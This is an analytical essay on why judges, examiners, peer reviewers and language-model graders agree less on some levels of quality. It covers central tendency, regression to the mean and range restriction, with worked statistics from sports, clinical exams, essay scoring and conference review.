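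Acrobatic and aerobic gymnastics have separate judges for artistry, who work from a detailed written code. Mercier and Heiniger were surprised to find that disagreement among these judges changed with quality in almost the same way as among execution judges. This suggests that assessing elegance does not by itself explain the pattern of disagreement among dressage judges.

People may therefore agree closely about excellent work only when they share a description of excellence, such as a routine free of listed faults. If excellence means having qualities that judges weigh differently, better work gives them more to disagree about, as might happen when reviewers choose papers for a conference. The evidence for this explanation comes from one exceptional sport. A stronger test would be whether dressage judges agree more about the best riders under clearer guidelines, which the sport's international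 federation was considering when Heiniger and Mercier wrote.

### Naming the ends of a range

Psychologists have studied a much simpler task called absolute identification, in which a person hears one tone at a time from an evenly spaced set and says its position in the set. Other versions use line lengths, brightness or the saltiness of water. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews decades of these experiments. People identify the lowest and highest items most accurately and those in the middle least accurately.

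People make errors in the middle of a range even when they can hear or see the differences between items. In one experiment, people could tell two neighboring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only two, but often misnamed them when they were in the middle of a larger set. Spacing the items more widely hardly helps. In another experiment, accuracy was almost the same whether the tones ran from 420 to 563 hertz or from 363 to 652.

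People do better at the ends partly because errors there can go only one way. A listener who hears the highest tone as even higher will still give the right answer. Correcting for this greatly reduces the advantage, so it explains much of the effect, as the limits of a scale do for opinion scores. But people also score lower in the middle on $d'$, a measure of how well they distinguish each item from the next. The advantage at the ends also persists when people use the end labels less often than the others, so a preference for those labels can't be the only cause.

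In some theories, people use the two ends of the range as anchors and estimate an item's distance from the nearer one, with error that grows with the distance. In others, an item at the end is easier to identify because it has fewer similar neighbors to confuse it with. Stewart and colleagues proposed that people compare each item with the one just before it rather than relying on a lasting memory of the whole range. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) criticized this model in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, and Stewart (2007) defended it in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* produced evidence against it.

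These experiments show that people can be more accurate at the extremes even without rules about faults, but they only partly fit the gymnastics results. In the laboratory, people are more accurate at both ends of the set they encounter, whatever labels those ends have. If gymnastics judges worked the same way, they should also agree about the weakest routines in international competition, and they don't. A perfect routine may give judges a clear reference point at the top of the range they see, but nothing comparable marks the bottom.

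### Borderline candidates

The sports studies use the same marks to measure disagreement and to set the reference score. Researchers who study clinical examinations can avoid this by filming actors who perform at a scripted level. In *Rating of physiotherapy student clinical performance* (Kirwan, Clark and Dalton, 2019), 153 Australian physiotherapists each watched one video of a student treating a patient and graded the performance as not adequate, adequate (the lowest passing grade), good or excellent. *Rating of physiotherapy student clinical performance in a paediatric setting* (Fulton, Myatt and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with videos of child patients and collected 59 ratings.

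Moe, Dahl and colleagues (2025), in *Validating an assessment and feedback instrument for use in dietetics education*, had 65 qualified dietitians rate student dietitians in three videos on a scale from 1 to 9, divided into unsatisfactory, satisfactory and superior. A panel of four dietitians supplied the reference scores. The table gives the share of ratings that fell in the intended category. The percentages for Fulton and colleagues combine their three scenarios.

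| Study | Failing student | Middle student | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirwan and colleagues | 97% | 43% | 89% |
| Fulton and colleagues | 100% | 43% | 95% |
| Moe and colleagues | 94% | 69% | 82% |

In the first study, 89% of the physiotherapists correctly separated failing from passing performances, and most of the confusion was between adequate and good. The low figures in the middle therefore mostly don't reflect doubt about who should pass. Kirwan and colleagues deliberately wrote the adequate performances to mix stronger and weaker parts, as real ones do, and the comments showed that different raters focused on different parts. An excellent student does nearly everything well, so it matters less which part a rater notices.

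The categories also make agreement easier at the ends of the scale. Both physiotherapy studies accepted either "good" or "excellent" for the best student but only "adequate" for the middle one. In the dietetics study, the panel gave the best student a 7, and a rater who gave a 9 still counted as agreeing because there is no category above superior. The difference disappears when exact scores are compared, since 16 of the 65 raters matched the panel's overall score for the satisfactory student and 16 matched it for the superior one. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of roughly 0.8, 1.4 and 1.2 for the three students, from worst to best. The corresponding variances are about 10%, 12% and 16% of the maximum the scale allows at each student's average, so the middle student's scores are not unusually spread out once we account for the ends of the scale.

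Examiners marking a detailed checklist also err more on borderline candidates than on excellent ones. *A pilot study of marking accuracy and mental workload* (Byrne, Soskova and colleagues, 2016) compared 20 doctors' marks with a key agreed by three tutors. Each item was worth up to 1, 2 or 3 marks. The average error per item was 0.47 for borderline failing performances and 0.24 for excellent ones. Byrne and colleagues suggest that examiners have to compare a borderline performance with the standard and choose a suitable middle mark, whereas they can just give an excellent one the highest mark. Errors on separate items partly cancelled out, and the median error in the total was 4 marks out of 57.

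The contrast was starker in *Assessment consistency in special care dentistry* (Morlock, Rampf and colleagues, 2026). Of 24 dentists, 23 gave an excellent oral examination the top grade and one gave it the second. For a moderate performance, 13 gave the third grade and 11 the second. Yet Morlock and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of −0.019, which would normally mean no agreement, and attribute it to the small number of performances and the narrow range of grades. The published grades suggest a different cause, because the figure matches a calculation that treats the dentists as the items and the two performances as the raters. Treating the performances as the items and the dentists as the raters gives a coefficient of about 0.88.

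Examiners don't consistently err in one direction on middling work. The physiotherapists tended to be generous. None of the seven who watched Fulton and colleagues' adequate student with an adolescent patient chose "adequate", and six chose something higher, though the video may have been better than its script. Zimmermann and Kadmon (2020), in *Standardized examinees*, found that German examiners were harsh. They trained medical students to perform at a set level in a surgery examination, and examiners recognized the excellent performances every time but called most of the borderline ones poor. Twenty examiners marked recordings of one task, for which the borderline students should have received about 17 out of 25, the pass mark. Experienced examiners gave them 15.15 on average, and inexperienced ones gave 13.50 and varied more. The students may have contributed to the low marks, since they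 found the borderline role harder to keep to.

Examiners may also give a middle grade because they are unsure. Shulruf, Damodaran and colleagues (2018) write in *Enhancing the defensibility of examiners' marks in high stake OSCEs*, a paper on practical clinical examinations, that examiners often call a candidate borderline because they lack the information for a clear decision. So when researchers sort candidates by assigned grade, the middle group will include people whose true quality is average and others whom the examiner couldn't place.

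### When judges share an error

The judges on a panel can agree with each other and still all be wrong. Heiniger and Mercier cite evidence that even experienced gymnastics judges miss many of the faults in a routine. In the fault-counting model above, suppose judges deduct 0.1 marks for each fault they notice, and notice 70% of them. A routine with 40 faults deserves a 6.0, but its average mark is 7.2, with a standard deviation of only 0.29. A routine with 10 faults deserves a 9.0 and averages 9.3. The judges overmark the weaker routine by 1.2 marks and the stronger one by 0.3, but we can't detect these errors from how much the judges disagree.

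Using the median as the reference can also make a better judge look worse. The international gymnastics federation handpicks some "reference judges" and gives their marks extra weight. Mercier and Heiniger found that in artistic gymnastics these judges came no closer to the panel median than ordinary judges, and advised the federation to remove the extra weight. That advice is reasonable if the median is close to the truth, but a judge who spots faults that the others miss will also be far from the median. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge that an outlying judge may be right. The federation often reviews videos after a competition to establish a more accurate score, but these scores weren't available for every performance, and they can be biased if the reviewers know the original marks.

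All the students in Zimmermann and Kadmon's study had learned to behave equally well towards the patient, whatever their level of medical knowledge. Examiners still gave the borderline students an average of 4.13 out of 5 for social competence and the excellent students 4.80. Experienced and inexperienced examiners shared this error.

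## The pull of scores towards the middle

Examiners who are unsure about a candidate often settle on a middle grade. Even graders who don't deliberately hedge score poor work too high and excellent work too low. Psychologists described this pattern, called central tendency, in people long before it appeared in the TOEFL scores given by the model that Gayed trained.

In early experiments, people judging lengths, weights and durations overestimated the small items in a set and underestimated the large ones, with a point of no error in between. Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913) reprints a 1910 article showing that this point moves with the set of items. Many researchers had taken it to be a fixed property of the senses, and some had tried to link it to the pulse or the swing of the leg.

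In the main experiment, ten students looked at a gray cardboard square for five seconds, waited five more, and picked the square that seemed the same size from 30 on a wall. They worked with five sizes at a time. After three trials with each size, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added a larger one. On average, the students judged a 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest of the five and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest.

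The sets only moved upwards, so a growing habit of overestimating squares could have caused the same change. In a second experiment, Hollingworth kept the small squares while adding larger ones. The error on a 5 cm square rose from 0.08 to 1.08 cm, as the theory predicts. The error on a 20 cm square fell from 2.63 to 1.57 cm, which rules out a general drift but is also the opposite of what a rising average should do. Hollingworth's explanation, that the students were still getting used to the many smaller squares, seems less convincing than the rest of the evidence.

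### Why an uncertain grader should score towards the average

Hollingworth thought people come to expect the middle value of a set and partly substitute it for what they see. Later psychologists showed that this can be sensible. *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* describes an influential account by Huttenlocher and colleagues, in which a person combines a noisy impression of an item with a more stable idea of its category, giving the category more weight when the impression is less reliable. Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, compare this to driving through fog, when prior knowledge of the road matters more than on a sunny day.

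The same reasoning applies to grading. Suppose the quality $q$ of a batch of essays follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$. The grader's impression $x$ of each essay is its quality plus a random normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The score with the smallest expected squared error is then a weighted average of the impression and the mean:

$$s = wx + (1-w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

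This is the Bayesian account of central tendency. A grader with perfect perception has $w=1$ and reports exactly what they see. As perception gets noisier, $w$ falls towards 0 and every essay gets nearly the same score. Random errors in the impression cancel on average, so work of quality $q$ receives an average score of

$$E[s \mid q] = \mu + w(q-\mu)$$

For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 with $\mu=3$, $\sigma_q=1.2$ and $\sigma_e=0.8$, $w = 1.44/2.08 = 0.69$, so essays that deserve a 5 get 4.4 on average and those that deserve a 1 get 1.6. The random spread of the scores is $w\sigma_e = 0.55$ at every level of quality. The root-mean-square error is also 0.55 for essays that deserve a 3, but bias raises it to 0.83 for those that deserve a 1 or a 5.

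If the grader reported raw impressions instead, the typical error would be 0.80 at every level. The pull towards the average therefore makes scores slightly less accurate at the two ends and much more accurate in the middle, where most of the essays are. Over the whole batch, it reduces the typical error from 0.80 to 0.67. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* makes the same point about judgments of size, where the bias can lower total error by making the estimates less variable.

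Rounding makes the contrast between levels more visible. If this grader must give whole marks, it gives the correct mark to 63% of essays that deserve a 3 but only 42% of essays that deserve a 5. The grader's perception is equally noisy at every level, but a researcher who counts exact matches might conclude that the grader can't recognize excellent work.

The weight $w$ is also the slope that recalibration would apply to the raw impressions, so the grader has in effect already recalibrated them. As with other recalibrated scores, the compression appears only when a researcher sorts by true quality, and the ranking doesn't change except where rounding creates ties.

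All this assumes that the grader's expectation is fixed and correct, but Glasauer and Shi found that it often isn't fixed. They analyzed an experiment in which 14 people saw a disk on a screen for between 0.4 and 1.9 seconds, then held down a key for the same length of time. People held the key about 0.1 seconds longer for each extra second in the previous trial's duration, which wouldn't happen if their expectation were fixed. Central tendency fell substantially when the same durations were ordered so that they changed only gradually from trial to trial. A model in which the expected average drifts between trials fitted eight people best, and a model with a fixed expectation was enough for the other six.

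Some researchers argue that scores are pulled only towards recent items, not towards the average, and *Central tendency biases must be accounted for* describes that debate as unresolved. The distinction matters in essay marking because, if the pull is towards recent items, an excellent essay will lose more marks after a run of weak essays than after a run of good ones, and these errors will change the ranking.

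### Why judges hold back extreme marks

People also avoid extreme marks for reasons unrelated to how clearly they perceive the work. An examiner who gives the first student an A has nothing higher to give if a much better student comes next. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, argue that judges avoid the ends of a scale early in a series to keep their later marks consistent.

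In one experiment, German football referees watched ten fouls and decided whether each deserved a yellow card. Experts had chosen fouls that deserved a card about half the time. Referees who saw the scenes in order, as part of a single game, gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each scene separately.

That result could also come from comparing each foul with earlier ones. A further experiment rules this out because every judge marked the same single gymnastics performance, as bad, average or good. The groups differed only in whether they expected to mark just that performance or eight. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert report that 57.2% of the first group called it bad or good, compared with 25% of the second. The groups were small, so these percentages represent 12 of 21 judges and 5 of 20.

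This affects students' grades in oral examinations. People graded recordings of real university examinations in sets of six. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when they came fifth and never when they came first. Poor performances failed 30.6% of the time when they came fifth and 22.4% when they came first. Professors who gave such examinations showed the same pattern as student graders. In a preliminary test, the effect disappeared when people gave all their grades at the end, although Unkelbach and Memmert warn that judges may form early impressions that still influence the final grades.

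An AI judge that scores each item in a separate request has no access to the rest of the batch, so neither recent items nor plans for later ones can explain its central tendency. If it expects average work, that expectation must come from its training or its instructions.

### Language models scoring clock drawings

Doctors screen older people for cognitive impairment by asking them to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. On one common scale, a drawing scores 0 if nobody could recognize it as a clock and 5 if it is accurate. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all since superseded, to score 597 drawings. There were 100 drawings at each level except level 0, which had 97. The models received a short description of each level and no examples. For comparison, the researchers trained vision models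 on other scored drawings from the same study of older Americans.

By the usual measures, GPT-5 came close to the best trained model. It was within one level of the reference score for 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for the trained model, and its mean absolute error was 0.67, against 0.52. But its errors were concentrated at the two ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a reference score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100.

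Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognize extreme drawings but avoids giving them extreme scores. Its scores at the bottom of the scale support this. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings at level 0 and to only 2% of those at level 1, so it could tell many of them apart but gave too few 0s. At the top, however, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings at level 5 and to 26 of those at level 4. A pull towards the middle would lower the scores of both groups but still leave more 5s at level 5. GPT-5 apparently couldn't separate the two levels when deciding whether to give a 5, or else the reference scores don't separate them reliably.

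Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the instructions. They first showed GPT-5 a set of 30 scored drawings, five from each level. The mean absolute error fell to 0.56, and GPT-5 scored 52% of the level-5 drawings correctly. At level 0, the share scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. They then described the task as rating image quality, because they suspected that medical language made the model cautious. The results got worse, with an error of 0.82 and only 5% of the level-5 drawings scored correctly.

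Scores for 386 drawings from patients in Thailand showed the same kind of compression. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences leads language models to avoid extreme ratings, but they did not test this. In their experiments, the effect persisted despite two obvious remedies. This is weaker evidence for a built-in tendency than they suggest, because other instructions, or a full set of worked explanations, might do better.

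### Language models scoring essays

A larger study, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, November 2026), found stronger compression in essay scores. Eighteen open-weight models scored 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, one essay at a time, using the official rubric and no examples. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection in which human raters scored each essay from 1 to 6.

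The models gave an average score of 4.00 to essays that the human raters had scored 6, and 2.15 to those scored 1. They gave a 2, 3 or 4 97% of the time, compared with 85% for the human raters. A typical model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. Only ten essays had a human score of 6, so the 4.00 average is based on few texts. But the typical model also matched the human score for just 3% of the 72 essays scored 5 or 6.

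Kimi-K2.6 scored essays only 0.01 points below the human raters on average, but it compressed its scores towards the middle like the other models, so average bias did not reveal the problem. Larger and newer models also compressed their scores. Taking the median of several models' scores did not help, because the models shared this tendency.

Rangel and Davalos also tested four proprietary Claude models on 50 of the essays. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 reported between human raters on this collection. The best open-weight model scored 0.610 on the same essays. The stronger models may compress scores less, but 50 essays are too few to show how they treat the rarest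 scores.

Part of the compression comes from essay length. Length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores and 0.42 with a typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth 0.78 points too low. Most of the weakest essays were short and most of the strongest were long, so a grader that gives less credit for length will appear to pull both groups towards the middle.

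Rangel and Davalos then tested how much recalibration could recover. They used 100 human-scored essays to choose new cut-points between the score levels, then applied them to the remaining 900. The table gives averages over 40 random choices of the 100 essays.

| Scoring method | Agreement (kappa) | Correct among human 5s and 6s | Correct among human 1s | Wrong by two or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
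| Best model, unadjusted | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model, new cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Average of three models, new cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models and length combined | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

New cut-points made the best model give extreme scores far more often, but they also tripled the number of large errors. A single model gives only whole-number scores, so if it gives a 4 to both adequate and excellent essays, no cut-point can separate them. Averaging three models' scores produced a finer scale and fewer large errors, but still did worse than counting the words in each essay. The largest gain came from combining the models' scores with essay length.

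In Rangel and Davalos's table, adding essay length changes the order of the essays, so it does more than correct how the models use the scale. This counts against their conclusion that poor calibration limits the models more than a lack of capacity does. Length reflects something that the human raters rewarded and the models mostly did not, which may or may not have been quality. Students with more to say write longer essays, but raters may also give credit for length itself, in which case part of the models' apparent error is really error in the reference scores. Rangel and Davalos acknowledge this and advise against using length to score essays when the result has serious consequences.

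Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, found a similar pattern when GPT-5.1 scored 450 essays from the same collection. Without examples, it matched the human score for 2 of the 26 essays that humans had scored 5. With 12 scored examples, it matched 8. They also split the grading among three specialist graders and made the final score 1 if any specialist gave a 1. With examples, this system correctly scored 22 of the 30 weakest essays, compared with 14 for a single grader. It also got more of the 2s right, so it did not give 1s to everything weak. It did no better on the 5s, where no similar rule pushed scores up.

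### How noisy reference scores imitate compression

All of these studies sort work by a reference score that may be wrong, and this alone can make a grader seem to compress the scale. Some of the essays that one rater scores 6 owe it to a lucky error. A second rater who is just as good will usually not repeat that error, so the second scores will average less than 6. If the two raters' scores have the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread, and are related by a straight line with correlation $\rho$, then

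$$E[\text{second score} \mid \text{first score}=x] = \mu + \rho(x-\mu)$$

This is regression to the mean. It happens even though neither rater compresses the scores, and the effect is the same if the raters swap places. The formula has the same form as the Bayesian account of central tendency, so the two are easy to confuse. Even a perfectly accurate grader would appear to pull the extreme scores of a noisy reference towards the middle.

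The essay study gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. The human scores average 2.94. If two human raters use the scale alike, their agreement of 0.745 can be treated as the correlation between their scores. A second rater would then average about 5.2 on essays the first scored 6, and about 1.5 on essays the first scored 1. The models averaged 4.00 and 2.15 on these two groups. Noise in the reference scores could therefore account for about 0.8 of the 2.0 points by which the models fell below the human score at the top, and about 0.5 of the 1.15 points by which they exceeded it at the bottom. It would account for less if the published scores combine several raters' scores.

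The overall spread of the scores confirms that regression to the mean is not the only cause of the pull towards the middle. Regression to the mean does not narrow a grader's scores, since the second rater uses the extremes as often as the first, but on partly different essays. Even a perfect grader, whose scores contain no random error, would have a spread of $\sqrt{0.745}=0.86$ times that of one human rater. The typical model's spread was 0.62 times that of one human rater, even though any random errors it made would have widened it.

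The slope of the line is the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores, multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread. For the typical model, this is about $0.53 \times 0.62 = 0.33$, so when the human score is one point higher, the model's score is on average about a third of a point higher. Stretching the model's scores to the human spread would raise the slope only to 0.53. The remaining gap between 0.53 and 1 comes from disagreement about which essays are better, including the disagreement about length.

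When the essays are sorted by the typical model's scores instead, an extra point from the model goes with about $0.53/0.62=0.85$ of a point from the human raters. Two interchangeable human raters produce a slope of 0.745 in either direction, so noise in the reference can't on its own explain the difference between the model's two slopes. The model's slopes are approximate because they combine medians for 18 models and use rank correlations in place of ordinary ones.

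Better-designed studies can separate the two effects. If two people have scored every essay independently, a researcher can select the essays that one of them scored 6 and compare the grader's average on those essays with the other person's. This selection favors neither the grader nor the second person, so if the second person averages 5.2 and the grader averages 4.0, errors in the first person's scores can't explain the 1.2-point gap.

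When no second rater is available, a model trained on the same kind of items offers a similar comparison. It can't predict random mistakes in the reference scores from the items, so it should show about as much false compression as any other accurate grader. In the clock-drawing study, the best trained model made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slope of GPT-5's average scores was only 0.049 lower than the trained model's. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence of extra compression in GPT-5, but the extra compression is much smaller than a reader would infer from the counts at levels 0 and 5 alone.

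Using equal numbers of drawings at each level did not remove the problem, because the researchers still selected them by reference score. Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 test drawings were at level 0. If the original scorers occasionally gave a 0 to a drawing that deserved a 1, such mistakes could make up a noticeable share of those 97. The trained model is a useful control because it faced the same mistakes, but it may also have learned habits of the original scorers that GPT-5 had no chance to learn.

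Averaging several reference ratings also helps, because false compression shrinks as the reference becomes more reliable, while a grader's own bias remains. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $n$ ratings has reliability $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With $\rho=0.745$, that is 0.85 for two raters and 0.92 for four. For essays with a reference score of 6, a perfect grader's average would rise from 5.2 with one rater to about 5.6 with two and 5.8 with four. A grader whose average stayed near 4 would itself be compressing the scale.

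### When examples correct the scores but not the ranking

Scored examples reduced compression in both the clock drawings and the essays. They might have helped the models recognize excellent work, or only shown them how often to give high scores. Exact matches alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a grader that gives more 5s will get more of the 5s right even if it chooses them badly.

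The second effect was strong in Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays, which used 55 scripts of five short essays each. Without help, five AI models gave marks that averaged 52.4 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11.0. The human marks averaged 66.3, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Giving the models the human markers' guidance changed little. The models then received five complete marked scripts, chosen to run from near the bottom of the human range to near the top. The models' average mark rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3, below that of the human marks.

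The examples cut the models' combined error to 3.16 marks without improving the ranking, but an error that low means little here. A calculation from the published figures shows that the human markers agreed so weakly that their average marks for different scripts must have been close together, with a standard deviation of at most about 2.9. Someone who gave every script a 66 without reading it would have missed the human average by roughly 2.3 marks, a smaller error than the models made even with the examples.

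Anyone who adds examples to an AI judge's instructions should therefore check the rank correlation before and after, on a task where people agree. In one such task from the same study, three AI models marked graphs that students and AI systems had produced for a laboratory course. The AI marks were again more bunched than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points compared with 21.8, but their rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.84 and 0.91. Recalibration could therefore help with the graph marks, but not with the order of the essays.

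## Why graders look worse among the best work

Grades for excellent work often look less reliable than grades for poor work, even when graders use the whole scale. In a much-discussed example from 2014, two separate committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as program chairs, look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

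| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

Committee 2 accepted 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, or 51%. It rejected 101 of the 123 that Committee 1 rejected, or 82%. The committees seem to agree about bad papers and to choose among good ones almost at random.

Most papers get rejected, so two committees will often agree on rejections by chance. Committee 2 accepted 44 of the 166 papers. If it had picked 44 at random, it would have matched about 27% of Committee 1's acceptances and 73% of its rejections. It actually matched 51% and 82%, each about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

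The two results match because agreement above chance, measured this way, is always the same for acceptances and rejections when two committees accept the same share of papers. The table therefore can't show whether the committees judged good papers less accurately than bad ones. If they had accepted three quarters of the papers, their acceptances would have looked more consistent than their rejections.

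Equal errors at every level of quality would produce almost the same table. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. If these averages followed a joint normal distribution and each committee accepted its top 26%, the committees would agree on about 52% of acceptances and 83% of rejections. The experiment was also small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true rate of agreement on acceptances could be from 38% to 62%.

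### Would a more selective conference be more arbitrary?

The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

They also estimated what would happen if the conference accepted fewer or more papers. The area chairs, who recommend decisions, had marked some posters as candidates for rejection and some rejected papers as candidates for acceptance. The committees had also picked a few papers for talks (orals) or special attention (spotlights). In the table, improvement on chance is the share of random disagreement that the committees avoided. The last column gives the improvement expected if the average scores follow a joint normal distribution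 with the observed correlation of 0.586, which implies equal errors at every level.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement on chance | Expected with equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% | 23% |
| All accepted papers except borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% | 34% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% | 37% |
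| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% | 39% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues correctly conclude that a much more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. But the last column shows that some of the added arbitrariness would occur even if reviewers judged the best papers as accurately as the rest. Few papers lie far above a very high cutoff, so small errors decide which papers pass.

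The observed agreement falls faster than it would if errors were the same size across the score range, so errors may be larger among the best papers, but the evidence is thin. One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with three in common. If errors were equal, we would expect about seven in common, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The organizers also considered how widely a talk would appeal, which isn't the same as quality. The 16.0% row is based on more papers, but it depends on the area chairs' notes about borderline cases, and some of those notes were out of date.

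The overall rate of disagreement makes the committees look better at picking the best papers. It falls from 23.0% for the actual decisions to 5.8% for orals and spotlights, because both committees leave nearly every paper out of that top group.

A more recent estimate also shows that equal errors can produce a lot of inconsistency. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) fitted a model to 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 for ICLR, another machine learning conference. The model assumes the same amount of reviewer noise for papers of every quality, but it still predicts that a second committee of four reviewers would reject between 23% and 40% of the papers accepted by the first, depending on the year. Tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the model predicted too little disagreement, 21.9% compared with 26.6% among papers that authors hadn't withdrawn. Adding randomness to the final decisions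 raised the prediction to 25.7%.

### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

Cortes and Lawrence had a second reason to think reviewers judge weak papers more accurately than strong ones. Seven years after the conference, they looked up how many citations each paper had. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the average review score had a correlation of 0.22 with citations (on a logarithmic scale). Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

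Scores vary less among accepted papers than among all submissions, because the conference selected papers with high scores. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size, an effect called range restriction.

Suppose the quality of a large set of essays has a standard deviation of 12 points, and a grader adds random errors with a standard deviation of 9. The scores then have a standard deviation of 15, and their correlation with quality is 12/15, or 0.8. Now give the same grader a group of essays so alike that their quality has a standard deviation of only 3.6 points. The errors still have a standard deviation of 9, but the correlation falls to

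$$\frac{3.6}{\sqrt{3.6^2+9^2}} = 0.37$$

In general, let $r$ be the correlation in the full group, and let $k$ be the standard deviation of quality in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. The correlation in the narrow group is then

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

In the example, $r=0.8$ and $k=0.3$. The formula assumes that the errors are equally large in both groups and that the selection doesn't depend on them.

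Range restriction makes this grader look worst in the middle of the scale, not at the top, when essay quality is normally distributed and every group has the same number of essays. The best 10% of essays have $k=0.41$, and the grader's correlation among them is 0.48. The middle 10% are much closer together in quality, with $k=0.07$ and a correlation of only 0.10. The top looks bad in many studies because researchers compare it with the whole range.

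The low correlation is still a problem for anyone choosing among excellent essays, because the grader will often pick the wrong one. A grader who makes smaller errors would help, but the low correlation doesn't show that this grader is less accurate on excellent essays than on others.

The formula also applies when scores are used to predict an outcome, with $k$ measured on the scores. If the conference accepts the top quarter of a normal distribution of scores, $k$ is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones. Range restriction would therefore explain 0.07 of the 0.17 difference that Cortes and Lawrence found. The remaining 0.10 is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

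Where the papers were published may also explain part of the difference. The accepted papers all appeared at the same conference, while the rejected ones ranged from papers published at other leading venues to preprints that no venue published. If the better rejected papers reached more widely read venues, those venues may have brought them more citations.

Citations also reflect more than quality. Among accepted papers, citations correlated much more strongly with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25) than with the quality score. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing raises both confidence and citations.

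### Agreement on grant proposals

A similar dispute concerns research grants. In 2018 Pier and colleagues collected 83 ratings of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. They estimated that the inter-rater reliability, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between proposals, was exactly zero. This share equals the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same proposal. Other researchers cited the result as evidence that grant review is completely arbitrary.

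Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, responded by analyzing ratings from the full range of applications. For 2,076 NIH applications, reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The values were similar, 0.37 and 0.64, for 72 applications to another biomedical program.

Range restriction explains most of the drop to zero among funded proposals, though perhaps not all of it. Pier and colleagues' proposals came from roughly the top 18% of applications. If reviewers' errors are equally large at every level of quality, a reliability of 0.34 should fall to about 0.10 among the truly best 18%. It should fall only to about 0.21 if the NIH chose the proposals as accurately as the average score of three reviewers would. Pier and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.14, which includes 0.10 but not 0.21.

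The estimation method can also produce a zero when the true value is higher. Standard methods give exactly zero whenever the proposals' average scores differ by less than expected from the disagreement between reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues show that this can easily happen by chance with only two or three reviewers per proposal.

They then ranked the proposals by average rating and recalculated reliability for the best ones alone. In the NIH data, reliability was exactly zero for any group smaller than the best 69%. It was also zero or close to it for groups smaller than the worst 45%. Erosheva and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to range restriction, and infer from the difference between the two ends that reviewers distinguish poor proposals better than good ones.

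Range restriction alone can't explain such large drops. Removing the 30% of proposals with the lowest true quality would reduce reliability only from 0.34 to about 0.20. The drops are also larger because Erosheva and colleagues used the same ratings to sort the proposals and to measure agreement. Choosing proposals with similar average ratings makes the averages vary less, but reviewers of the same proposal still disagree as much as before. This leaves little or no variation to attribute to differences between the proposals.

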